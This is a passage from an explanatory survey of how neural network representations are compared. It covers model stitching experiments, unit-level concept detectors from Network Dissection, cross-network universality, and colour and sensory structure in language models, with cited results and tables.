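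Layers trained only on the shapes of digits named the colours of the squares with 100% accuracy. Leaked shape information cannot explain this result, because the input contained no digits. The rise from 99.0% to 100% does not show an improvement, because the two figures come from different tasks and the coloured squares are much easier.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from the original procedure, in which the joining layer learns the same task as the receiver. The control's purpose is to rule out one explanation of the earlier result, which did follow that procedure. This answers a possible objection from defenders of stitching, that the control tests something nobody had proposed.

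An untrained sender with random weights also reached 100% on the coloured squares at every cut, so the sender's training isn't necessary here. Random convolutions keep ten plain colours distinct, and a simple classifier could read the colour perfectly from each layer of an untrained ResNet-18. On greyscale digits, the same kind of classifier's accuracy fell from about 98% in the early layers to 83% at the last. This also limits the control that Bansal and colleagues used, because an untrained sender fails when the task is hard enough that random layers lose the relevant information, but an easy cue such as background colour can survive those layers.

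### Relabelling ten clusters

Smith and colleagues think the joins work because the sender's activations fall into well-separated clusters, one for each class. The joining layer then only has to move each cluster to where the rest of the receiver labels it correctly. It makes no difference which property of the image formed the clusters.

A made-up example shows that this takes only three colours and two units per network. The last column gives activations that the receiver's remaining layers classify as the digits 0, 1 and 2.

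| Background | Sender's units (x, y) | Receiver's units |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1, 0 | 4, 1 (classified as 0) |
| green | 0, 1 | 2, 5 (classified as 1) |
| blue | 0, 0 | 0, 3 (classified as 2) |

A joining layer that outputs 4x + 2y for the receiver's first unit and 3 − 2x + 2y for its second sends each colour to the digit in the same row. Other pairings work equally well. With 4 − 2x − 4y and 1 + 4x + 2y, red goes to 1, green to 2 and blue to 0. Weighted sums of n units plus constants can send up to n + 1 cluster centres to any positions, provided the centres are not specially aligned, such as three on one line. Ten classes therefore require nine units, and the early layers of a ResNet-18 already have 64 channels. Early cuts are still harder in practice, because the joining layer must use the same weights at every position in the picture.

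Smith and colleagues tried such a re-pairing on real networks. They cut a digit-recognition network, joined it to itself with a new layer, and trained that layer with every label shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. At the later cuts, the joined network was as accurate as the original, even though the original's activations for a 7 must differ from those for an 8 for it to tell them apart.

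They also removed the sender. They picked ten random points in activation space, generated 6,000 artificial examples around each, and trained the joining layer to pass these to the Digit receiver. This "clustered noise" was fully compatible with the receiver, although it was not derived from any image. When they spread the examples further from their centres, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0%, while the intact network used in that test scored 98%. So the separation of the clusters affects the score even when the clusters contain no information about the world.

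*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) supports this reading with a proof that training a joining layer in the standard way minimises the usable information about the label that the receiver's activations would add to the sender's. Information is "usable" if the kind of joining layer and classifier being used can extract it. For ten equally common digits, the label carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. On Correlated images the colour alone supplies all of it, so the shape adds nothing, and a colour network can replace a shape network without loss. If colour and digit varied independently and the label were the digit, the colour would supply 0 bits and the shape 3.3. As with the red things and triangles whose correlation was 2p − 1, the outcome depends on how the cues are correlated in the test images.

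### Photographs, textures and birdsong

Sorting coloured digits is an easy task, and perhaps only easy tasks produce such tidy clusters. Smith and colleagues repeated the experiments with ResNet-50, a deeper network, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They ran each of these experiments once and offered the results as supporting evidence, since nobody knows for certain which cues such large networks use.

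In the birdsong experiment, the receiver had learned to recognise ten kinds of bird from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. The sender was an ImageNet network, and the joining layer learned to sort photographs from ten ImageNet classes. In another experiment, the receiver had been trained on Stylized ImageNet, which alters the textures of the photographs and is meant to force networks to use shape. The sender was an ordinary ImageNet network, and earlier work had found that such networks favour texture.

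| Cut before | Photographs to birdsong network | Photographs to Stylized network | Clustered noise to ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 15.4% | 58.4% | 4.8% |
| Block 2 | 19.0% | 58.6% | 4.1% |
| Block 3 | 25.0% | 61.5% | 96.6% |
| Block 4 | 46.2% | 65.3% | 100% |
| Block 5 | 75.6% | 70.4% | 100% |
| Final classifier | 88.4% | 74.3% | 100% |
| Accuracy to beat | 78.0% | 60.2% | 76.1% |

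The birdsong result is weaker than it sounds. The join beats the birdsong network's own accuracy only at the last cut, where only that network's final classifier remains. A final classifier is a set of weighted sums, and adding another set in front of it still gives weighted sums. Unless the birdsong classifier's ten outputs are redundant, the joining layer can therefore turn it into any linear classifier of the photographs. The 88.4% reflects the ImageNet sender much more than anything learned from birdsong. The noise result is stronger evidence because it already holds before the third block, with most of the receiver still in place.

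Joining in the opposite direction, from the Stylized network to the ordinary ImageNet network, reached at most 49.2%, far below the required 76.1%. Smith and colleagues suspect that the Stylized network simply separates its classes less well, as it scores only 56.2% on its own images. Comparing texture with shape is also less clean than comparing colour with digits. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) criticises the images researchers usually use to measure such preferences, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Traces of shape can remain in the supposed texture, and people and networks do not recognise the two cues equally well.

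Failed joins are also hard to interpret because training may miss a joining layer that would work. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* reports that the usual ways of training this layer do badly on large pretrained vision models, especially when the models are joined at early layers, even though these models can be joined.

### Stricter joining layers

Smith and colleagues tried to fix this by making the joining layer even simpler, with a penalty on the size of its weights. They used a colour network as sender and a digit network as receiver. Under a mild penalty, the join stayed above 99.8% at every cut. Under the heaviest penalty, it failed at several cuts, but so did a join between the colour network and itself. No setting they tried allowed the colour network to be joined to itself but not to the digit network.

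Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, propose fitting the joining layer so that its output is as close as possible to the receiver's own activations at that point for the same image, instead of training it to get the labels right. They call this direct matching. They argue that training on labels can produce activations that lead to the right answers but are unlike any the receiver normally has.

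They checked both methods on ten ResNet-18 networks by asking which layer of a network is most similar to a given layer of the same network. The answer should be the layer itself. Joining layers trained on labels identified it in only 63.75% of cases, while direct matching did so every time. Direct matching would also detect the shifted labels, because the activations for an 8 poorly match those the receiver has when shown a 7.

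However, it would not fully solve the problem of cues. In Correlated images, every red background comes with a 0, so a joining layer can learn to turn "red" into the receiver's typical activations for a 0. The match would get the class right but miss differences between handwritten 0s. Exposing the difference in cues requires images on which the two networks should disagree.

### Inputs that one network treats alike

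Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, generate such images from the sender itself. They argue that ordinary stitching ignores invariances, changes to an input that don't alter a network's activations. They require compatibility in two directions. The sender's activations must be good enough for the receiver to do the task, and inputs that produce the same activations in the sender must produce similar ones in the receiver.

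The images come from a method that Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, had used to compare networks. Two inputs x and x′ are identically represented by a network m if m(x′) = m(x), where m(x) is the list of activations at some layer. Exact equality is hard to achieve, so in practice the requirement is

‖m(x′) − m(x)‖ / ‖m(x)‖ ≤ δ

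for some small δ, where the double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector. To find an x′, a program starts from random pixels and adjusts them step by step until the activations are close enough to those for x. The result may look nothing like the original picture to a person.

For two-way stitching, the joining layer learns from pairs of this kind, with the receiver's own responses as the target. If the sender is a colour network that responds identically to a red 0 and a red 7, the joining layer passes on the same activations for both, so the combined network gives them the same label. The intact digit network would label one 0 and the other 7. If ten digits and ten colours varied independently, a combined network with one label per colour could match a perfect digit network on only one image in ten. On Correlated images, the same combined network could match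 it on every image.

Actual results are less extreme. Athanasiadis and colleagues measure how closely the combined network's class probabilities match those of the intact receiver. For networks that rely on different information in CIFAR-10 photographs, agreement under ordinary stitching was high again by the deeper layers, even with direct matching. The two-way test gave sharper drops where one would expect the networks to differ. The team also added small pixel patterns that revealed the class, which neither network had been trained on. Ordinary joining layers learned to exploit these patterns, while two-way ones mostly did not. The two-way method only works if the joining layer learns from the receiver's own responses. When the layer learned from class labels instead, the method behaved like ordinary stitching, even on the generated images.

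Earlier work by Nanda and colleagues gives some figures for judging how much a low score means. They took pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random initialisations. For each pair, they generated images that one network represents identically to the originals, then used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how similar the other network's activations were for the generated and original images. CKA compares tables of similarities and runs from 0 to 1. They also used CKA in the ordinary way, to compare the two networks on the original images. The first measurement, of shared invariance, gives two scores per pair because either network can serve as the reference.

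| Training of the two networks | Ordinary CKA | Shared invariance | Shared invariance, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both standard | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 | 0.085 and 0.064 |
| Both adversarial | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 | 0.096 and 0.078 |
| One of each | 0.536 | 0.405 and 0.509 | 0.054 and 0.070 |

In adversarial training, the network also learns from images altered slightly to cause mistakes. The networks in the first row had the same design and training photographs and were almost identical by ordinary CKA, yet their shared invariance was only about 0.6. A low score does not show that two networks learned from different data, or even that they use cues a person would call different. A researcher needs to know how low the score is for networks that differ only in their random start before attributing a low score to the data.

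The last column comes from a search for images that are alike for one network and as different as possible for the other. The search succeeded against every pair, including the adversarially trained networks that had scored above 0.93. Because it can find such images for almost any two networks, a good score applies only to the kind of image that the generating program happens to find.

If the networks disagree on a generated pair of images, that is still solid evidence that they do not respond to the same properties. However, the disagreement does not show which properties differ, and the images may be ones no camera would produce. Like any other behavioural test, this one cannot detect a difference that lies only in the networks' histories.

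### Naming the cue

Shortcut learning occurs when a network relies on a rule that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere, as in the stars and moons example from Geirhos and colleagues. Ordinary stitching can make a network that has learned a shortcut appear equivalent to one that has learned the intended rule.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, define similarity in a way that separates the two. They assume that a few independent variables generate each input, such as an object's shape and its background. An intervention sets one variable to a new value and leaves the rest unchanged. A network is invariant to interventions on a variable if they do not increase its average error. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to interventions on exactly the same variables. On these assumptions, a network that is invariant to two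 interventions separately is also invariant to both together, so researchers do not need to test every combination.

For the coloured digits, the definition clearly separates the Digit network from the Colour network. Randomising the backgrounds of Correlated images while keeping the digits' labels makes the Colour network fail, but the Digit network still works. The definition also separates two networks that both use colour. The Colour network ignores digits, but the Colour-Only network, which was trained without digits, scores 100% on plain squares and 68.6% when digits appear on them.

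Lubana and colleagues ran the same kind of test on photographs. They added a 3×3-pixel box to CIFAR-10 images, at a position that depended on the class, and trained one ResNet-18 with the boxes and another without. Randomising the boxes greatly reduced the first network's accuracy but didn't change the second's. They also measured the error along a straight line between the two networks' weights. They argue that networks use different mechanisms if this error rises even after the units are reordered, and it did rise between these two. After ordinary fine-tuning, which continues a network's training on new data, the error often doesn't rise between the old weights and the new ones. Retraining on images without the boxes may therefore leave the network still relying on them, so a network's most recent training data can be a poor guide to which cues it uses.

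The definition requires somebody to list the variables first. Researchers who don't think of the hospital's metal token in an X-ray, for example, won't randomise it. Generating inputs doesn't require such a list, so the two approaches can be combined. Researchers can search for images on which the networks differ, guess which property is responsible, and then vary that property by itself.

### From layers to single units

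All these experiments compare whole layers, and a successful join does not imply that any unit in the sender has a counterpart in the receiver. In the three-colour example, the joining layer mixes both sender units into each receiver unit. The Colour network may have a unit for red, and the Digit network may have a unit for 0, but the joins would work just as well if neither unit existed.

A test of single units would have to prevent the joining layer from mixing units. Bansal and colleagues note that this layer can be restricted to any family of simple functions, including permutations, which only reorder the units. To test one pair, the experimenter could replace the receiver's unit with the sender's, rescaled by a slope and a constant, and leave the rest of the receiver's layer alone. The joining layer then cannot rearrange ten clusters, because its input is a single number. If the output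 barely changes, the replacement plays the same role in the receiver, provided that switching off the original unit does change the output. This check is needed because the original unit may have had no role.

On Correlated images, even this test could not distinguish a unit for red from a unit for 0. The test images therefore need to show every digit on every background colour, with several handwritten examples of each of the 100 combinations. A unit for red would respond to all ten combinations with a red background, and a unit for 0 would respond to all ten with that digit. Many units would probably respond to a mixture of colour and shape, such as a red background with a curved stroke in the middle.

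The idea of identically represented inputs can in principle be applied to single units, but two images match far more easily on one unit's activation than on the hundreds or thousands of activations in a whole layer. If a unit's activation is zero for most images, as is common with the ReLU function, all of those images count as identical for it. Finding two images that produce the same activation in one unit but not in another would therefore be easy and would show little. A more useful test would start from an image that strongly activates both units, change only the colour or only the digit, and see which unit's activation falls. Running the same test on networks trained on identical data from different random starts would show how often two units respond differently for reasons unrelated to the data.

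## Object detectors in networks trained on scenes and on objects

Early evidence about single units with the same function came from networks trained on photographs. In 2014, five researchers at MIT compared two networks of the same design, one trained to name scenes such as bedrooms and the other to name objects such as dogs. The scene network had units that responded to lamps and buildings, even though no one had trained it to recognize them.

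### One design, two collections of photographs

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) compares two networks that share the AlexNet design, which has five convolutional layers followed by three further layers. The object network learned from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories, and the scene network learned from 2.4 million photographs in 205 categories from a collection called Places. Because the design is the same, any systematic difference between the two networks must come from the training data. Both the photographs and the labels differ, so the comparison alone cannot show which of them matters.

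The two networks respond to similar kinds of images in their early layers but diverge in later ones. Zhou and colleagues ran about 200,000 images through both networks, half of them photographs of objects and half of scenes, and picked out the 100 that most activated each layer. In an early layer, 55 of the 100 were object photographs for the object network and 47 for the scene network. In the last hidden layer, 78 were object photographs for the object network and 24 for the scene network.

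To identify what each unit responded to, paid workers looked at the 60 images that most activated it, with the relevant region marked. They wrote down what the regions had in common and pointed out the exceptions. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen of these responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type of lamp. The object network had fewer units that detected objects, and fifteen of them responded to dogs, which make up many of ImageNet's categories.

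Zhou and colleagues considered two explanations for which objects got units in the scene network. The number of units for an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appears in scene photographs, and 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it is the best clue. Another experiment also suggests that an object's usefulness for recognizing scenes matters. They removed pieces of a photograph one by one for as long as the network still named the scene correctly, and in 87% of bedrooms the bed was among the pieces left.

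A lamp unit in the scene network therefore exists because detecting lamps reduces the network's errors in naming rooms. ImageNet has categories for table lamps and lampshades, so a lamp unit in the object network would exist because it reduces errors in naming lamps. The two units would have the same apparent function but different groundings.

### Naming units by overlap

Asking people about every unit is slow. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers with a collection of images in which people or programs had already marked the regions belonging to 1,197 concepts. These include objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. The method works as follows:

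1. Run all the images through the network and record each unit's activation at every position.
2. For each unit, find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge the unit's map to the size of the image and mark the region where the activation is above that level.
4. Compare this region with the region for each concept, using the score

overlap = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one of them),

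where both counts are totals over the images with labels of the relevant kind. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the score is above 0.04, and if several concepts qualify, it takes the name of the highest.

The threshold is low enough that a unit's region and a concept's region of equal size need to share only about 8% of their area, since sharing a fraction x gives a score of x/(2 − x). Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. In the last convolutional layer of a scene network, people accepted 71% of the automatic names as good descriptions, compared with 91% of names written by other people.

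Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer journal version, break down the units of that layer for which raters agreed on a description:

| Kind of concept | Units out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Object | 114 |
| Texture | 23 |
| Scene | 21 |
| Part of an object | 16 |
| Colour | 12 |
| Material | 8 |
| No agreed description | 62 |

Bau and colleagues compared networks by counting the distinct concepts that at least one unit detected. Networks trained on Places detected more concepts than those trained on ImageNet, and deeper architectures detected more than AlexNet. Networks trained without human labels, for instance to reassemble cut-up pictures or predict the sound that goes with a video frame, had many texture detectors but few object detectors.

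One of these networks learned to add colour to black-and-white photographs, and it developed almost no colour detectors. It also has units that detect people's heads, which cannot use skin colour because the network receives no colour as input. If a head unit in another network uses skin colour, the two units have the same label but rely on different cues. Bau and colleagues didn't test whether any head unit uses skin colour.

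### Mixing the units

Single units may not deserve names. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of them. They compared the images that most activated a unit with those that most activated a random direction, and the images in each set seemed to share a theme. If this is right, a lamp unit is not special, because almost any direction in the layer would look like a detector for something.

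Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating a layer. Suppose a layer has a lamp unit with activation a and a grass unit with activation b. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with two new units, (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. The first responds equally to lamps and to grass. No information is lost, because subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2 gives back a. In general, a rotation Q turns the list of activations f(x) into Qf(x), and the network's answers stay exactly the same if the next layer first undoes Q.

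Applying a random rotation to the 256 units of the scene network's last convolutional layer reduced the number of distinct detectors by 80%. Each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones, with weights typically about 1/16. In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test ten times on a scene network and ten times on an object network. The number of detectors fell in both, and fell more in the scene network, which started with more. They also froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original units and to 51.7% with rotated ones, so the upper layers can learn almost as well from rotated units as from the original ones.

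The drop counts strongly against the claim that units are no different from random directions, at least in these networks. The journal version also suggests why Szegedy and colleagues came to a different conclusion. One rotated direction looked like a consistent head detector when judged by the patches that activated it most, but its overlap with heads over the whole collection was lower than that of the best single unit. (Random directions in the language model BERT can also look meaningful when people judge them by their top examples.)

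The rotation test shows that two networks can give identical answers even though only one has a lamp unit. Ordinary training choices may have a similar effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors, though accuracy was slightly higher with it. Bau and colleagues suspect that it helps the network rotate its units as it learns. If a researcher finds a lamp unit in only one of two networks, the other may still represent lamps in a direction that combines several units.

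### A bus unit in each network

Network Dissection makes it easy to find matched pairs, such as a bus unit in a scene network and a bus unit in an object network. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested several such units on photographs. They used 100 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, including 300 of school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses. For each unit that Network Dissection had named "bus", they counted the buses among the 100 photographs that activated it most.

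| Network | Units named "bus" | Highest overlap score | Buses in the top 100, unit with highest overlap | Buses in the top 100, best unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet | 25 | 0.11 | 0 | 58 |
| GoogLeNet trained on Places | 17 | 0.17 | 27 | 41 |
| VGG-16 trained on Places | 7 | 0.15 | 45 and 53 (two units tied) | 53 |

A random choice of 100 photographs would contain 0.3 buses on average, so even 27 is ninety times the number expected by chance. Most of these units are clearly related to buses. But in the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest overlap had no buses in its top 100 photographs. Its average activation was about three times as high for buses as for other photographs, though something else activated it more strongly. The bus units with the highest overlap in the two GoogLeNets therefore have different functions despite their shared name,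 at least on these photographs.

The test may be a little harsh, because ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, and a street scene labelled as something else can contain a bus. Single labels would not explain why a butterfly unit fails to respond to some butterflies, though. Gale and colleagues describe an AlexNet unit for which 59 of the 60 most activating images showed monarch butterflies, which makes it a monarch detector by the standard of the 2014 study. Yet the unit's activation was zero for 72 of the 1,241 monarch images that the network classified correctly. They conclude that the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other categories.

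### What a shared name leaves open

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) tried to improve the names by combining concepts with "and", "or" and "not". They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places. The average overlap was only 0.059 with single concepts, barely above the threshold, and rose to 0.099 with combinations of up to ten. One unit that Network Dissection names "bullring" responds to tennis courts, baseball fields and sports fields in general, apart from football fields. In a random sample of 128 units, 31% were polysemantic.

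Another unit's best short description was "cradle or bus or fire escape". Mu and Andreas interpret it as a detector for vertical rails, a concept the collection has no label for. A unit like this could easily be named "bus" if the test images contained more buses than cradles. A unit in another network might get the same name by responding to large windows.

Overlap scores cannot rule this out. One unit could cover the upper half of every lamp and another the lower half. Each would have an overlap of 0.5 with the concept "lamp", far above the threshold, but their overlap with each other would be zero. Two units can also cover exactly the same pixels for different reasons. A unit's activation at one position depends on a patch of the surrounding image, about 70 pixels wide in the scene network's last convolutional layer, so a unit could be active at the lamp because of the bedside table underneath.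 Blocking out parts of the image, as Zhou and colleagues did in 2014 to measure these patches, can show that the lamp itself matters, but not whether the unit uses its shape, colour or glow.

The level chosen in step 2 also affects the names. In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues describe a unit for paintings and a unit for horses. When they lowered the level so that more of each unit's activity counted, the best name for both was "brown". Both units may rely partly on the color brown, or paintings and horses may simply often be brown in photographs.

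None of these studies tested whether matched units in the scene and object networks use the same cues. For lamps, the test would require pictures of switched-off lamps, lamps in odd colours, lamps in a field, and bedside tables without lamps. It would also need a second scene network, trained from a different random start, as a baseline. Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet on Places from several random starts and found similar numbers of detectors each time, but this doesn't show that the detectors used similar cues.

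Retraining provides some indirect evidence. Zhou and colleagues continued training the object network on scenes, then compared the names of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer before and after. The names of 139 units stayed the same and 117 changed. Among those that changed, the old and new concepts had similar shapes in 47 cases, similar textures in 31 and similar colours in 18. For example, a unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls. This suggests that the unit had relied on something like a white, streaky texture all along, and that this texture was put to a new use when the network was trained on scenes. Retraining in the other direction, from scenes to objects, left 135 names unchanged.

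### Matching units without names

Two other methods compare networks without labelling their units. In one, Lenc and Vedaldi used a joining layer to stitch a scene network to an object network. Early layers could be swapped with little loss of accuracy, but later layers were less compatible, which agrees with the diverging preferences that Zhou and colleagues found. Successful stitching doesn't show that two networks use the same cues, because a joining layer can also connect a network that uses colour to one that uses shape.

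In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) directly matched single units across networks that included classifiers, networks trained without labels, one trained on images with captions, and image generators. They ran generated images through the networks and correlated the activation maps of pairs of units, position by position. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's best matches. They found units with counterparts in networks that differ in design, task and training data, and called them Rosetta neurons.

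This is better evidence for shared units than a shared name, because two units that cover opposite halves of every lamp would not match. But it is still a correlation over one set of images, so a unit for glow could match a unit for lampshades if the generator always draws glowing lamps.

### From two networks to 162

Places and ImageNet differ in both their photographs and their labels, so comparing them does not show which of the two makes the networks differ. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, varied the two separately. They compared weights instead of activations, after rotating one network's layers to match the other's as closely as possible. Their score is 0 if the learned weights are as dissimilar as those of a randomly rotated copy, and 1 if they are as similar as two samples of units from the same population.

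Networks trained on different photographs, including two sets of 100 ImageNet categories with none in common, had similar weights through much of their depth, though the similarity faded towards the output. Guth and Ménard then kept the ImageNet photographs but assigned the labels at random, so that the network had to memorise them. The similarity score between this network and one trained on the real labels was only about 0.2. But two networks trained with different random labels were similar up to the fifth of eight layers. The task can therefore matter more than the photographs, though memorising random labels is an extreme case. Because the method rotates layers before comparing them, it can show that networks share directions but not whether they share units.

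In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) also compare something like directions, across 162 networks. They recorded the activations in each network's second-to-last layer for 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, and computed how similar the activations were for each pair of photographs. From these similarities they extracted 50 dimensions per network. Each dimension assigns every photograph a number, zero or higher, for how strongly the dimension is present in it. For example, one dimension might have high numbers for all photographs of animals.

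To score agreement between two dimensions w and v, they use the squared cosine,

s = (w · v)² / (|w|² |v|²),

where w · v is the sum of the products of the two lists and |w|² is the sum of the squares of w. For three photographs with strengths (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0), this gives 4²/(5 × 5) = 0.64. They paired the 50 dimensions of one network with those of another so as to make the total agreement as high as possible. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 networks. Lists without negative numbers agree somewhat even by chance, so they shuffled the photographs to measure chance agreement and corrected the score so that chance is 0.

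The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Two runs of the analysis on the same network typically reach 0.84, so the most universal dimensions achieve 64% of the realistic maximum. Untrained networks, raw pixels and random noise scored near zero. People who looked at the top 64 photographs for each dimension found no common theme for 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. In the most universal group, 80% had a theme that involved the kind of object, alone or together with its appearance. However, dimensions specific to one network contributed as much to its similarities as universal ones did.

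Universality is a correlation over a fixed set of images, so it does not imply that networks share cues. As a control, Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis on photographs of objects in cluttered rooms and from unusual angles. The ranking of the networks by average universality stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The ranking therefore probably doesn't depend on one image collection, but the control doesn't test whether a given dimension still picks out the same objects when a cue is missing.

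They then looked for what makes a network's dimensions universal on average:

| Factor | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | no relation (correlation −0.04) |
| Number of weights | no reliable relation (0.08) |
| Design (64 networks trained on ImageNet) | no significant difference |
| ImageNet with 1,000 or about 21,000 categories (12 networks) | no significant difference |
| Different web collections of captioned images (7 networks) | scores unusually close together |
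| Task, with design and photographs fixed (23 networks) | clear difference, highest for naming objects and scenes |
| Prediction of activity in monkeys' visual cortex | correlation 0.74 |
| Prediction of people's similarity judgements | correlation 0.76 |

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice, task or dataset explains universality. But some of these comparisons are small, and narrow training data do seem to matter. Four other networks differed only in their training photographs. The one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored between 0.102 and 0.106. The networks in the task comparison, all trained on one specialised collection, also scored well below the median of 0.22.

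The link with human judgements may be causal. Mahner and colleagues examined nine networks given extra training to match people's judgements of which objects are similar, and found that universality had risen in eight. The dimensions that networks share may therefore partly reflect the categories people find useful, which also determined the labels and captions that many of these networks learned from.

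## Networks trained on text and networks trained on images

The scene and object networks both learned from photographs, though from different sets. A language model such as BERT learns from text alone, by predicting missing or upcoming words. If it has a unit for lamps, it learned that unit from sentences about lamps. An image network and a text network cannot take the same input, so researchers compare them using paired inputs, such as a photograph and its caption or a colour sample and its name.

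### Colours learned from words

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared three language models' representations of colour words with CIELAB, a system that locates each colour by its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours in CIELAB roughly matches how different they look to people.

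To place words in this space, Abdou and colleagues used a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour samples. The position of "maroon", for example, is the average position of the samples that people called maroon. Eighteen words occurred often enough to use. To represent these words in the language model's space, they put each one into simple sentences such as "the skirt is red" and averaged the activations. They then tabulated how similar the 18 words were to one another in each space and correlated the two tables.

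The correlation (Kendall's τ, which compares rankings) reached 0.24 in BERT's best layer. BERT and CIELAB therefore rank two entries from the table in the same order roughly 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation is weak, but it disappeared when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours, and it was higher in larger versions of BERT. FastText, an older and simpler method for representing words, did about as well as BERT, with 0.23.

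A second test seems to give a much stronger result. Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activations to the CIELAB coordinates of the 330 samples. In the best layer of one model, ELECTRA, the map explained 78 percentage points more of the variation in colour than maps fitted to shuffled colours.

But the map's input for each sample was an average of the activations for the words people had used for it, weighted by how many people used each word. If 30 people called a sample blue and 21 called it turquoise, the input was 30/51 of the activations for "blue" plus 21/51 of those for "turquoise". With 18 words and many more units, a linear map can assign each word almost any CIELAB position and then place each sample between the positions of its words. This should work nearly as well if the activations for each word are random numbers, because the survey's weights already supply the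 information about colour. Shuffling the colours destroys that information too, so the control does not reveal the problem. Counts of which words occur near each other in text scored 70 to 72 points on the same test, close to the language models' scores. The correlation between the two tables is therefore better evidence, although it looks less impressive.

In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) studied newer models and colour descriptions in ten languages, using CKA to compare each layer with CIELAB. On sets of 122 English descriptions, the five text-only models peaked at 0.20 to 0.26 and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer. Representations of the same colours described in different languages were more similar to one another, at 0.60 to 0.71 in the first layer and 0.29 to 0.56 in the last.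 Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a geometry of colour language that is partly shared across languages and only weakly tied to perception.

Even the weak match with perception may be partly due to shared words. In three of the five models it peaked at the first layer, where the network has only looked up its stored numbers for each word. "Dark green" and "light green" are similar there because both contain "green", and they also name similar colours. The match peaked at 0.31 to 0.41 for descriptions with a basic colour word, but at 0.10 or less for descriptions without one, such as "dull teal".

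Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, gave language models colours as codes such as #9B081A rather than as words. The three pairs of characters in each code give the amounts of red, green and blue. In the middle layers of several models, the colours formed a circle much like the colour wheel, which weakened in later layers. They found a similar rise and fall for musical notes given as frequencies in hertz. A language model could derive the colour circle from the digits in the codes, or from web pages that list the codes next to colour names. Both routes are very different from that of an image network, which receives colours as pixel values from a camera.

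### Ratings across the senses

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) looks beyond colour, comparing language models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's ratings on the same scales. Some scales had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is. Others asked how strongly people experience what the word refers to through each sense, or through actions with body parts such as the hand or foot. The models agreed best with people on the non-sensory scales, less well on the sensory ones and least on the scales for actions. Models that had also been trained on images came closer to people on scales related to vision.

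Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome the study as a way to separate what language and sensory experience each contribute to concepts. But a model's ratings only imperfectly reflect what its activations contain. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a later study in which training models on a subset of the human ratings substantially improved their performance. Before this training, the models may have lacked the information, or had it but used the rating scales badly. The ratings also cannot show whether any single unit tracks a property such as how strongly a thing smells.

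### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much broader claim that neural networks trained on different kinds of data, including text and images, "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the networks supposedly learn to model the reality behind them.

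They measured agreement with a nearest-neighbour score:

1. Take n photographs with their captions. Run the photographs through an image network and the captions through a language model.
2. For each photograph, list the k photographs with the most similar activations. For its caption, list the k captions with the most similar activations.
3. Count how many items are on both lists and divide by k.
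4. Average over all n pairs.

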